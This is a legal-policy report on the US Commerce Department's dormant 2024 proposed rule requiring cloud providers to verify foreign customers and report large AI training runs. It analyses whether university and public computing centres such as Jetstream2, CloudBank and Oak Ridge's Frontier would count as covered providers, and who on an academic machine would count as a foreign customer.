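# Cloud know-your-customer rules for AI training and their application to university and public computing centres

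## The 2024 proposal, its status, and the computing centres in question

Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing would require anyone who rents out computers over a network to identify their customers. The most complete attempt at such rules in the United States is the Department of Commerce's proposal of 29 January 2024. It would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to tell the government when one of them trains a large AI model on the provider's machines. Commerce has not made the proposal binding, and one of the two presidential orders behind it has been revoked.

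The proposal is aimed mainly at commercial companies. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying primarily to the private sector. But universities also lend out computers, and a university cluster may hold the same graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips most AI models are trained on) as an Amazon data centre. A researcher in Lisbon could rent eight GPUs from Amazon by the hour, or could get a login at an American university through a colleague there and use eight for free. If Amazon should have to know who that researcher is and what the GPUs are being used for, should the university have to know as well?

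### Infrastructure as a service and know-your-customer checks

Cloud companies sell computing at several levels, from finished software, such as webmail or a chatbot, to the use of the machines themselves (processors, storage and network connections), on which customers can install whatever they like. This last level is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The test in the proposed rule is whether the customer can run software "that is not predefined". IaaS is the relevant level for AI because training a model means running one's own code on many GPUs, often for weeks, which a chatbot subscription does not allow.

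"Know your customer", or KYC, comes from banking. Banks must ask anyone opening an account for a name and address and check them against a passport or other evidence, to avoid moving money for fraudsters or terrorist groups. In the United States, banks do this under a written Customer Identification Program (CIP). Commerce adopted both the name and the standard in its proposed rule, under which a cloud provider's CIP would have to let it "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce bureau in charge of the rule, cited these existing duties in other industries as its model in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024).

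Cloud providers have usually asked customers for much less. When Commerce inquired in 2021, companies said they collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though most wanted an e-mail address and a means of payment.

### From an order about hacking to a rule about AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (White House, 2021), on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. The order addresses hacking and does not mention AI. Foreign attackers rent American servers and use them against American targets. By the time investigators get the records through the courts, the attackers have moved to other servers and destroyed the evidence. Foreign resellers, who buy American capacity and sell it on, make the attackers even harder to trace.

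Trump's order gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose regulations requiring IaaS providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. Providers would have to record at least the customer's name, national identification number and address, source of payment, e-mail and telephone details, and the internet addresses from which the customer logs in, with the date and time of each login. The Secretary could exempt any provider, or any type of account or customer, from the identity rules after consulting the heads of defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence. The Secretary could also impose "special measures", which are bans or conditions on the accounts of particular foreign persons or of people in particular countries.

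Trump based the order on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The emergency in this case is the one President Obama declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity. The order's basis in this law largely explains why the duties apply to foreign customers and mostly not to American ones. It also means that the authority depends on a president renewing the emergency every year.

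Commerce missed the July 2021 deadline. On 24 September 2021 the Department of Commerce (2021) published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for views that an agency can issue before it drafts a rule. It drew 21 comments, not many for a rule that would affect the whole cloud industry. The later proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), summarises them. Many commenters supported record-keeping. Some wanted the broadest possible definition of a provider, to catch as much foreign hacking as possible, while others wanted a narrow one that excluded companies selling only finished software. Some doubted that the scheme would work, since a capable attacker knows how to get round an identity check. Most worried about cost, and several warned that foreign customers would move to providers based abroad.

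Commenters also disagreed about exemptions. Many hoped that providers with good security practices could avoid the identity rules, while others thought any exemption would defeat the purpose of the order. Commerce kept an exemption. It also dropped the national identification number, which it judged too burdensome to check and unnecessary to establish someone's identity.

The AI provisions were added late in the drafting. Commerce sent its draft to the White House budget office for review on 16 August 2023, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News, and the official description of the rule that autumn still mentioned only the 2021 order. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). Section 4.2(c) required Commerce to make IaaS providers report whenever a foreign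 person deals with them to train a large AI model that could be used in malicious cyber activity. Each report had to at least identify the foreign person and disclose the training run. Section 4.2(d) required Commerce to make American providers ensure that their foreign resellers also check identities. The budget office cleared the combined text on 19 January 2024, and Commerce published it ten days later, with comments due by 29 April.

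The AI duty was added to an existing draft rule. The rule's definitions of provider, product and account come from the 2021 order, which was aimed at anonymous servers. Nobody wrote them with model training in mind, let alone model training at a university.

### What the proposal would require

The proposal would add sections 7.300 to 7.310 to Part 7 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Four duties would fall on every U.S. provider of IaaS:

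- It would have to identify its customers under a written CIP, work out which of them are foreign, and verify the identity of those who are, together with any foreign individuals who own or control them.
- It would have to keep the resulting records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.
- It would have to certify to Commerce each year that its CIP is in place and up to date.
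- It would have to file a training report on learning of a dealing with a foreign person that could let that person train a large AI model of the kind the rule describes.

A provider would also have to require its foreign resellers to run their own CIPs. Commerce could exempt a provider from the CIP duties if the provider showed that it had a satisfactory programme for deterring abuse of its machines.

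The Secretary could also restrict accounts after finding, for instance, that a significant number of people in some country obtain American IaaS for malicious cyber activity, or that a particular foreign person has a pattern of doing so. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary would have to consider its cost to American providers and its effect on legitimate business. The 2021 order bars any such measure until 180 days after the identity rules become final.

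Commerce expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule. That year has not begun.

### Where the rule stands in December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He left in place Executive Order 13984, which he had issued in 2021. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), a notice dated 24 March 2026, extended the emergency underlying that order for a year beyond 1 April 2026. The notice lists Executive Order 13984 among the steps taken under the emergency and marks only Executive Order 14110 as revoked. Only the parts of the proposal based on Executive Order 13984 therefore still rest on an order in force.

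| Part of the proposal | Order behind it | State of that order |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and verify foreign customers | 13984, section 1 | In force |
| Keep records | 13984, section 1 | In force |
| Certify the CIP yearly | Commerce's own device for carrying out 13984, section 1 | In force |
| Restrict accounts | 13984, section 2 | In force |
| Make foreign resellers verify identities | 14110, section 4.2(d) | Revoked |
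| Report training runs | 14110, section 4.2(c) | Revoked |

The instruction behind the training report, the only part of the proposal about AI, is therefore no longer in force, but the report may still have some legal support. Section 7 of the 2021 order lets Commerce make the rules necessary to carry out the order's purposes, which include deterring foreign hackers from using American cloud services. Commerce could argue that requiring reports on the training of models suited to hacking serves that purpose. The argument is weakest in the case that matters most for research, where a foreign customer is training a large model and has shown no sign of malice. Commerce has had no occasion to make this argument, and no court has had to rule on it. The reseller duty has somewhat stronger legal support because the 2021 order already calls for identity checks on a "sub-lessee" as well as on the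 direct customer.

Commerce has not finalised the rule or, as far as the public lists show, withdrawn it. The Unified Agenda is the government's periodic catalogue of the rules that each agency is working on. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists many of the bureau's entries in the spring 2025 edition, but the customer-identification rule is not among them. Two of the listed entries could be mistaken for it but are separate rulemakings. One concerns cloud computing products and services and belongs to a programme on the security of the technology supply chain. The other would set up reporting on advanced AI models and computing clusters.

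The next edition is the Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations*, which covers the year to 31 October 2026. It was public by mid-July, when Kreinik (2026) described it for importers in *Commerce Department Publishes Rulemaking Docket*. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, covers it in more detail and sorts the entries into short-term, long-term, completed and withdrawn. The customer-identification rule appears under none of these headings. Both lists are selections made for trade lawyers and their clients, so one missing entry proves little by itself. But two in a row, with no final rule almost three years after the proposal, suggest that Commerce has put the rule aside.

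The proposal is dormant and currently requires nothing of universities or companies. It has not expired, though, and the order behind its identity checks is still in force, so Commerce could take it up again. Commerce would have to drop the training report or find a new legal basis for it, and after so long a gap would probably want a fresh round of comments. Meanwhile, Commerce has addressed foreign use of American chips through a separate export-licensing rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

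### The public computing centres

In this report, a public computing centre is any university, government-funded or subsidised facility that gives researchers computing time free or below cost. These centres differ enormously in size and in how much freedom they give users, which matters because the rule depends on whether people can run software they choose.

Most of these centres grant access through allocations rather than letting researchers open an account with a credit card. A principal investigator, usually a university faculty member, applies for time on behalf of a project, explaining the science and estimating how much computing it needs. Staff or a panel of other scientists review the request. If they approve it, the project gets a budget, counted in hours of machine time or in credits, and the investigator adds the students, postdocs and outside collaborators who will do the work,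 each of whom gets a login. The centre has therefore looked closely at the investigator and the project, but it relies to varying degrees on the investigator to vouch for the other users.

**Campus clusters** are the most common kind. The University of Florida's HiPerGator is one of the largest. A 2025 upgrade added 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, in 63 servers of eight. A faculty member sponsors a group and pays for a share of the machine, and the group's members request accounts under that sponsor. They submit programs to a scheduler, which queues the jobs and runs each one when enough processors are free, rather than taking over a machine as they would at Amazon. They can still run their own code, including code that trains a model.

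**Jetstream2** is much closer to a commercial cloud, and using it is much the same as renting from a company, except for the bill. Indiana University runs it with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), and it opened in 2022 with 360 Nvidia A100 GPUs. A user starts a virtual machine, a slice of a physical computer that behaves like a whole one, and has full administrator's rights over it. The user can install any software, leave a service running for months, and reach it from anywhere.

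Researchers get access to Jetstream2 through ACCESS, an NSF programme that handles requests for time on machines at universities and research centres around the country but owns no supercomputer itself. The applicant must work at an American institution. Requests come in four sizes. The smallest, Explore, offers up to 400,000 credits for a short project description, and graduate students can apply for it. The next two offer up to 1.5 million and 3 million credits and require more explanation. Anything larger needs a full proposal, which a panel reviews. The project then exchanges its credits for time on whichever machine suits it, at a rate that varies by machine.

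The **National AI Research Resource** (NAIRR) works in a similar way, but specifically for AI. The NSF launched it as a pilot on 24 January 2024, five days before Commerce published its proposal. Both came out of Executive Order 14110, in which Biden told one agency to widen researchers' access to AI computing and another to monitor foreigners' use of it. The pilot continued after the order was revoked. It pools time on federal supercomputers with cloud credits, hardware and models that companies donate, so its size cannot be given as that of a single machine. Researchers at American institutions submit short proposals, and reviewers match the successful ones to a resource. Several hundred projects have received time.

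The **Energy Department's supercomputers** are much larger. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, entered service in 2022 with 37,632 AMD GPUs, about 75 times the number in Florida's upgrade. The largest share of its computing time is allocated through a yearly competition called INCITE, in which scientists review the proposals and laboratory staff judge whether the code can make use of so large a machine. Researchers at foreign institutions may apply. Winners who publish their results pay nothing, while a company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost. Each user's home institution signs an agreement with the laboratory before work begins.

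**State pools** are the newest kind. Empire AI is a consortium of New York universities and research institutes, funded with state and private money. Its machines are at the University at Buffalo, and its second system, Beta, has 288 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Each member divides its share among its own researchers, so a scientist at Cornell applies to Cornell. California's counterpart, CalCompute, is still a plan. A state law of September 2025 set up a consortium to design a public computing cluster, which is due to report by 1 January 2027. The law provided no machines, and there is no procedure yet for getting computing time.

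**CloudBank**, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center runs with the University of Washington and the University of California, Berkeley, uses public money to give researchers time on commercial clouds. Scientists who apply for certain NSF grants can include a cloud budget in the application. The NSF sends that part of the money to CloudBank, which opens accounts for the project with Amazon, Google, Microsoft or another company and tracks the spending. CloudBank has no GPU count of its own, and each project's budget limits how much computing it can use. The researcher's code runs on the same commercial machines that Commerce's 2024 proposal was aimed at, but a university acts as an intermediary between the cloud company and the researcher.

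## Whether a university or public centre counts as a cloud provider

The proposal's duties fall on American IaaS providers, which section 7.301 defines as any U.S. person that offers an IaaS product. The definition has no exception for universities, non-profit bodies or free services, so on the text alone, most public computing centres that serve outside users would count as providers. It is less clear whether the definition covers universities that serve only their own people, machines whose users cannot change the operating system, and centres that belong to a government.

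### The words of the definition

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an IaaS product as something "offered to a consumer" that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources and lets the consumer run software "that is not predefined", including an operating system. The provider typically controls most of the hardware, while the consumer controls the operating system, storage and applications. The definition includes virtual machines, whole physical machines for a single user, and "managed" products, where the provider handles part of the system's configuration or maintenance.

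Most of this wording closely follows a 2011 definition of cloud computing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is also part of Commerce. The NIST definition is a useful guide because the proposal leaves several of the words undefined.

NIST uses "consumer" for anyone who uses a cloud service, and it counts a system that one organisation runs for its own departments as a cloud. A physicist on a campus cluster would fit that meaning, but not the everyday one of a member of the public who buys something. Commerce must also mean more than members of the public, since its proposal contains many rules about accounts that companies hold.

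A university is not exempt just because its users pay nothing, since the definition covers "complimentary or 'trial' offerings". "Complimentary" means free of charge, though Commerce was probably thinking of the free trials that cloud companies use to attract customers. Universities have a slightly better argument from the definition of an account as a "formal business relationship", because a grant of computing time for basic research is not business in the ordinary sense. But an application, an award letter and signed terms of use are formal enough, and if "business" meant "paid", the word "complimentary" would have no effect.

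Commerce wrote "software that is not predefined" where NIST had written "arbitrary software". Both phrases presumably mean that users can run their own programs. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centres and cloud companies, complained that the proposal defines neither "software" nor "predefined", so even a blogging platform might qualify. It pointed to an earlier comment in which the Motion Picture Association argued that web hosting and domain registration qualified.

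One proposal to Commerce would narrow the definition to software that can execute code capable of harming other systems, and only where the customer has complete control over what the software contains and does. Choosing from ready-made scripts and templates would not be enough. The change would exempt blogging platforms but not campus clusters, where researchers write and compile their own code and could write a program to guess passwords as well as one to simulate a protein.

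Academic machines differ most from a commercial cloud in who controls the operating system. On most clusters, the centre's staff install and maintain it, and users cannot alter it. But the definition only describes customers as "typically" having that control, and it expressly includes managed products.

The provider must also be a U.S. person, a term that includes any entity organised under federal or state law. An entity is a "partnership, association, trust, joint venture, corporation, group, subgroup, or other organization". A private university clearly meets this definition. So does a campus abroad that is legally a branch of an American university, because the definition includes foreign branches. A separately incorporated subsidiary abroad would fall outside it, since Commerce does not treat American providers' foreign subsidiaries as American. The list of entities does not mention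 governments.

In the preamble (the explanation that precedes the text of a rule), Commerce says it made the definition "expansive" because foreign attackers can use many kinds of service. It names proxy services, the servers that translate domain names into numerical addresses, and content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to readers. The law firm Fenwick pointed its clients to the same passage in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* (Slack, Duffy and colleagues). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that customers of these services cannot run their own software, and that the preamble therefore contradicts the rule's text. If Commerce is willing to read the software test that loosely, a cluster on which people do run their own code easily meets it.

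### Universities that serve only their own people

The preamble also explains that the definition includes every service whose user does not control the hardware "but rather contracts with a third party to provide access" to it. A chemist who runs a job on her own university's cluster has not contracted with a third party, because her employer owns the machine. On this view, a cluster that serves only the university's staff is equipment, like a microscope, and the university is not offering anyone a product. The definition of a customer supports this view, since a customer is someone who "contracts with an IaaS provider" to have an account.

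The argument is good but not conclusive. The remark about third parties is in the preamble and would not become part of the regulations. Commerce also wrote it to show how broad the definition is, so it is an awkward basis for an exemption. NIST's example of a cloud that serves the departments of one organisation also weakens the argument. Read literally, the words "group" and "subgroup" in the list of entities could make a laboratory a separate entity that buys computing from its own university, as faculty groups at Florida do when they pay for a share of HiPerGator. That reading is strained, because a laboratory is normally part of the university in law and cannot make a contract with it, and Commerce more likely chose those words to cover loose associations such as hacking groups.

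Students are harder to classify than staff. A doctoral student paid from a grant works for the university much as staff do. An undergraduate who gets free GPU hours for a personal project is using a service the university provides to her, and her enrolment gives her a contract of sorts with the university. The Commerce Department could reasonably treat the two differently, though nothing in the proposal suggests that the department considered either.

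A cluster used only by staff and students for university business is probably outside the proposed rule, but few research clusters are that restricted. For example, a researcher in Lisbon who has a login through an American colleague is neither staff nor student, so the university is giving a third party access to its hardware. The proposal sets no minimum number of outside users, so a single outside account could make the university a provider. Whether the customer would then be the researcher or the sponsoring colleague is a separate question.

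### Clusters, virtual machines and notebooks

Suppose a campus cluster has outside users. They run their own programs, but only through the scheduler, and university staff control the operating system. The university could argue that the cluster is a shared instrument and that its users lack the control that defines infrastructure as a service.

A batch cluster with outside users is more likely than not a covered product, although the argument that its users don't control the operating system is reasonable and a court could accept it. The main test in the definition is whether users can run their own software, and they can. The sentence about the operating system includes the word "typically", so it reads as a description rather than a requirement. On many clusters users can also bring containers, which package a program with most of the operating-system files it needs, so they have more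 control than the argument suggests. In addition, if using a scheduler were enough to exempt a machine, Amazon could avoid the rule by putting its GPUs behind one, and a foreign customer could still train exactly the same model.

Jetstream2 is the easiest case to classify as an IaaS product. The definition expressly names virtual machines and includes free services, and Jetstream2 gives users at institutions across the country full control of their virtual machines. The only substantial doubt concerns its operator, Indiana University, because it is a state institution.

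It is less clear who would have to carry out the duties. Indiana runs the machine, but ACCESS handles the requests for time on it. ACCESS arguably "offers" Jetstream2 too, although it provides no processing of its own. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition raised a similar problem with commercial clouds, where one company may own the machines while another deals with the customer, and only one of them may have the customer's details. The proposal puts the same identity duties on both. In the academic case, the allocation programme would have the application and the university would have the login records.

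It is less clear whether the definition covers a hosted notebook, a web page in which the user types code and sees the results while the code runs on a distant machine. Universities use notebooks for teaching and increasingly for research. The industry would call many of them "platform as a service", which means the provider supplies a ready-made set of tools and the customer builds on top of it. BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, reads the definition as excluding platforms and finished software, because the customer is using something the provider has defined in advance. BSA supports excluding them, but it was unsure enough of its reading to ask Commerce to write the exclusion into the text.

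BSA was right to be unsure, because users write their own code in a notebook even if the platform is predefined. A research notebook that has a GPU attached and lets users install further packages can train a model much as a virtual machine can. The chance that the proposed text covers it is about even, perhaps slightly better. A teaching notebook with a fixed set of packages and little computing power is probably outside the rule, although students can still write any program that the packages allow. BSA's amendment would exempt most notebooks, whatever hardware is behind them, because its test depends on the platform's main purpose and who manages the machines. A university could then stay outside the rule by offering its GPUs only through notebooks.

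### Shared centres, state universities and federal laboratories

Regional and national centres cannot argue that they serve only their own people. A centre that gives computing time to researchers from forty other universities is supplying hardware to third parties, in most cases under a written agreement, and if those researchers can run their own code, it is almost certainly offering an IaaS product. Empire AI in New York is a slightly harder case, but it would probably also be a provider, with its member universities as customers. The universities could say that they are sharing a machine they jointly own, but a consortium with its own legal existence is a separate entity from its members, and the list of entities includes "joint venture". If the argument about in-house use is right, Cornell would not become a provider merely by dividing its share among its own scientists.

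Under the proposal, a centre that counts as a provider does not have to verify an account once it has established that the customer and all beneficial owners are U.S. persons. Most accounts at a national centre that deals only with American institutions might therefore be exempt, depending on whom the centre has to treat as the customer.

Many of the large academic machines belong to state universities. Florida, Indiana and all three universities behind CloudBank are public. American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the government unless the context shows otherwise, and the Supreme Court has applied that presumption to states. A state university could argue that it is an arm of the state and so is not a "person" under the proposal.

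Two pieces of evidence from Commerce suggest that the rule might not cover public bodies. The list of entities does not mention governments, and Commerce states in the proposal that the rule would not produce a federal mandate for state, local or tribal governments. The second is weaker evidence than it seems. Commerce says the same of the private sector in the same sentence, and the rule would plainly impose duties there, so the statement cannot mean that the rule would bind nobody. Commerce made it under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, which has a cost threshold and an exception for national security, and either could explain the wording.

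On the other hand, many state universities are corporations whose boards can sue and sign contracts, and the proposal covers entities organised under the laws of "any jurisdiction within the United States". Public universities also accept that the same bureau's export controls apply to them. When a new export rule took effect in September 2025, three associations of research universities, COGR, AAU and APLU, wrote to the bureau that their members take its requirements seriously. APLU represents public and land-grant institutions. Exempting only states would also have the strange result that Cornell, a private university, would have to check a foreign user whom the public University at Buffalo could ignore. A state university that is otherwise a provider is probably covered, though this is less certain than for a private one, and least certain where the university is legally a department of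 the state rather than a separate corporation.

Whether an Energy Department laboratory counts may depend on who employs its staff. The government owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory and its Frontier supercomputer, but UT-Battelle, a company set up by the University of Tennessee and the research institute Battelle, runs the laboratory under contract. UT-Battelle is an entity organised under American law. It lets outside researchers run their own code on Frontier, so it offers an IaaS product under the wording of the definition. It could argue that the department makes the offer and that it only carries out the department's programme. Many sanctions orders under the same emergency-powers law expressly exempt official federal business carried out by contractors and grantees. The proposal's definitions contain no such exemption, though one would have helped both UT-Battelle and a university running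 a machine on an NSF grant. The contractor is more likely covered than not, but this is one of the least certain conclusions here.

A federal agency that runs a machine itself is very probably not covered. The presumption about the word "person" is strongest for the federal government, and it would be odd for Commerce to fine another department under an order the President addressed to his own administration. The National Energy Technology Laboratory is the only one of the Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories that federal employees run. It could therefore be exempt while Oak Ridge is not, even if both gave the same foreign scientist the same access.

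### Passing on commercial cloud time

Some institutions have no machines to offer and provide access to a cloud company's instead. The proposal's rules on resellers cover this arrangement. They define a reseller account as one used to obtain IaaS products in order to offer all or part of them to others, whether or not the reseller charges for them. An American reseller would count as a provider and have its own duty to identify customers, although it could adopt the cloud company's CIP by agreement.

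A university that buys time on Amazon's cloud for its own laboratories is an ordinary customer, for the same reason that an in-house cluster is probably not a product. CloudBank, by contrast, obtains cloud accounts for researchers at other universities. It therefore fits the definition of a U.S. reseller fairly well, and it doesn't matter that it makes no profit.

CloudBank is probably a reseller, but this depends on its contracts. It is a reseller if it holds the cloud accounts itself and gives researchers access to them. If the researcher's own university makes the agreement with Amazon and CloudBank only pays the bill, then CloudBank is handling money, not offering computing. A commercial broker between CloudBank and the cloud companies would add another reseller to the chain without removing CloudBank from it.

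The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted a narrower category, limited to products bought for resale with the provider's express permission. It also complained that the proposal leaves unclear when a company that combines rented computing with its own features stops being a reseller and starts offering a new product. Neither narrowing the category nor clarifying that point would obviously help CloudBank, because the cloud companies know what it does with the accounts and its budget-tracking tools do not alter the machine the researcher uses.

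When a company donates cloud credits through the National AI Research Resource and a project spends them directly on that company's cloud, the company is still the provider. The NSF, a federal agency, only matches the project with the company. Using credits does not exempt the arrangement from the rule. Commerce's examples of transactions that a provider would have to report include an investment in a foreign company paid partly in credits for the investor's computers.

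Public programmes abroad can also be resellers. If a European research council opens an account with Google and distributes the capacity to universities in its country, it would very likely be a foreign reseller, meaning any foreign person who has set up an account to provide IaaS to a third party. It could not easily object that it is a public body. BSA read the proposal as applying to American providers' government customers as well as private ones, and asked for exceptions for governments that pose little risk. If the council instead only gave researchers money and they opened Google accounts in their own names, each researcher would be a direct foreign customer.

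In the research council's case, the duty would fall on Google. It would have to make the council run a CIP, and end the arrangement within 30 days if it learned that the council had failed to fix a problem. This is one of the parts of the proposal that rested on the revoked order, so the question is less pressing than the one about CloudBank.

A foreign programme that runs its own supercomputer would be outside the proposal, even if every chip in it came from Nvidia. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that the two presidential orders give Commerce power only over American providers, and that anyone wanting to avoid an identity check can go to a foreign one. Data centres in third countries are instead addressed by the export rule announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing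 Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

### What Commerce had in mind

The text may cover universities, but there is no sign that Commerce meant it to. In its impact analysis, Commerce identified a "core group" of about 25 American IaaS providers. It set an upper limit of 1,837 by adding the 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau had counted as telecommunications resellers in 2020. Commerce admitted that most of those firms probably do not resell cloud computing, but it had no better figure. For its paperwork estimates, it used roughly the midpoint, about 900.

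The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought Commerce's lower figure of 25 was implausible for such a broad definition. It proposed a closer Census category, for firms that provide computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, which had more than 17,000 entries in 2021. That is almost 700 times Commerce's figure, and the coalition took the gap as proof that the definition has no clear limits. But the Census files universities under education, so neither category would contain them, and Commerce could not have found them by this method even if it had wanted to regulate them. The count shows that Commerce did not look at universities, but it doesn't show that Commerce decided to leave them out.

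Much of the rest reads as if Commerce had companies in mind. The annual certification would cover the provider's "customer bases in foreign jurisdictions". A provider that wanted an exemption would need its board of directors or senior management to approve its anti-abuse programme. Commerce included instructions for recording the address of a customer organisation that is not a business, but no such instructions for providers that are not businesses.

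The commenters did not address whether a university or public centre counts as a provider. SIIA (2024), an association of nearly 400 software and information companies, complained at length that "large AI model", "training" and "covered transaction" were vague, but it did not dispute the definition of an IaaS product. BSA wanted platforms and software removed from that definition, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted all of it rewritten. All three were speaking for companies. Feldgoise and Dohmen work at a university, but they also discussed providers without raising the question.

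Federal officials can name universities in a proposed rule when they intend to regulate them. Another cybersecurity proposal of 2024, on the reporting of cyber incidents, named colleges that take part in federal student aid as "covered entities". EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, and five other higher-education groups opposed it. If the Commerce Department had thought of universities as cloud providers, it would have had reason to expect a similar response. It did nothing to invite or avoid one, which suggests that it did not have universities in mind.

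Commerce's treatment of small providers counts against these arguments. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires an agency to consider less burdensome alternatives for small entities, which include small non-profit organisations as well as small businesses. Commerce considered excluding small providers altogether but refused, reasoning that even a small provider with unregulated access could give attackers a way into the wider network. That refusal covers a small private college with a few GPUs, though it does not directly cover a large university. But if Commerce would not exempt a company with five employees because attackers might use it, it is unlikely to have meant to exempt a university with hundreds of GPUs without saying so. Commerce also conceded that the rule might affect "groups that are not easily categorized at present", which leaves room for kinds of provider that it had not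 thought of.

If Commerce adopted the text unchanged, the broad wording would probably prevail over the evidence that Commerce expected the rule to apply more narrowly. Courts begin with the words of a regulation and turn to the agency's own view only if the words remain ambiguous. An impact analysis that overlooked a group does not make them ambiguous. The words are clear enough to cover Jetstream2, apart from the question of state universities. They don't clearly cover an in-house cluster or a notebook, so a court could exclude these based on the signs that Commerce was thinking of companies, particularly since the rule would carry criminal penalties and courts are reluctant to punish people under unclear rules.

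Commerce's estimate of the number of providers includes no universities, which could also help a university challenge a final rule that keeps the same wording. A court can strike down a rule if the agency failed to consider an important part of the problem. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition has already accused Commerce of this for understating how many providers the definition covers, and a university could make the same complaint with better evidence because the estimate leaves universities out entirely.

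## Who counts as a foreign customer on an academic machine

If a university did count as a provider, it would have to verify the identities of only its foreign customers. Foreign students and researchers are common in American laboratories, but most would not count as foreign customers because they live in the United States, and under the proposal anyone located there is a U.S. person.

### The definitions

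The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal defines a customer as a person or organisation that contracts with a provider for an account. It defines an account as "a formal business relationship" for providing IaaS products to a person, in which the provider records the details of the transactions. One account in this sense may include many of the username-and-password logins that computing centres usually call accounts.

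A U.S. person is an American citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder), an entity organised under American law, including its foreign branches, or "any person located in the United States". Everyone else is a foreign person, and a foreign customer is a customer who is a foreign person. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over a customer or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. Commerce presumably added beneficial owners to stop foreigners from avoiding the checks by renting through an American company.

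For universities, the words about location matter most. Citizens and permanent residents are U.S. persons wherever they are, while everyone else is a U.S. person only in the United States, so nationality alone doesn't make anyone a foreign customer. A doctoral student from India on a campus in Ohio is a U.S. person, whatever visa she holds, and so is a professor from Munich visiting Berkeley for a month. An American citizen who teaches at Oxford is also a U.S. person, as is a green-card holder who spends a year in Seoul.

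The proposed text is clear enough that people located in the United States count as U.S. persons, but this is easy to miss. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for online privacy, told Commerce that a U.S. person is generally a citizen or a green-card holder, and worried that very few documents could prove that status (CDT, 2024). That description leaves out people who are merely located in the country, so it would make every foreign student on an American campus a foreign customer. A cautious provider could make the same mistake, or could decide that it was simpler to check everyone without an American passport.

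Under the deemed-export rules, by contrast, a university that releases controlled technology to a foreign national in its own laboratory has generally exported it to that person's country, unless the person has a green card.

The Energy Department's laboratories also go by nationality when they admit users. ALCF, the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, requires everyone who is not an American citizen to get authorisation before using its machines. Argonne therefore already screens many people whom Commerce's proposal would count as U.S. persons, such as Canadians with green cards.

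### The university, the investigator or the user

Section 7.302(d) exempts an account from the rules entirely if the customer and all beneficial owners are U.S. persons. If any of them is foreign, the provider would have to collect and verify that person's details.

On a commercial cloud, the customer is usually obvious. A company signs up, pays the bill and gives logins to its staff. An academic allocation, however, goes to a project, and several parties make agreements before work begins.

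At the Energy Department's largest centres, the best candidate for the customer is the researcher's employer. INCITE, which allocates time on Frontier and on Argonne's Aurora, requires every participating institution to accept a user agreement and warns applicants to have an authorised signatory ready. Argonne does not use this agreement for its discretionary awards, which researchers often use to prepare for a full application. The type of customer could therefore differ between two groups using the same supercomputer.

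Elsewhere the principal investigator looks more like the customer. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) allocates its machines to a single investigator per project, who is responsible for how everyone else on the project uses them. ACCESS also gives the investigator primary responsibility for a project. However, many universities don't allow professors to sign contracts for the university, so an investigator who accepts a centre's terms may be making a personal agreement or none at all.

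Each user could also be treated as a customer, because ACCESS's acceptable use policy is arguably a contract with each of them. Everyone with a login has to accept the policy, promising to use the machines only for the approved project and agreeing that the centre or the investigator may cut off their access.

The number of customers depends heavily on who counts as one. According to NERSC's *By the Numbers 2024*, the Energy Department's computing centre in Berkeley had about 11,600 users that year, from roughly 850 institutions, working on 1,179 projects. It would have about 850 customers if institutions count as customers, at most 1,179 if lead investigators do, and about 11,600 if every user does.

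The choice also decides whether many foreign users come under the rule at all. Suppose a researcher in Lisbon has a login through a colleague at an American university:

- If the American university or the colleague is the only customer, the customer is a U.S. person and the account drops out. The centre would not have to find out who the Lisbon researcher is.
- If each user is a customer, she is a foreign customer, and the centre would have to verify her identity.
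- If every participating institution signs, as under INCITE, her employer is a foreign customer. The centre would then have to verify the University of Lisbon, but not necessarily her.

The proposal's wording doesn't settle whether the customer is the institution or the investigator. The definition of a customer refers to whoever makes the contract, which favours the institution when it signs. The definition also includes the phrase "any individual or entity", so one project could have several customers. The definition of an account slightly favours the investigator, because a centre normally records usage against the project's allocation.

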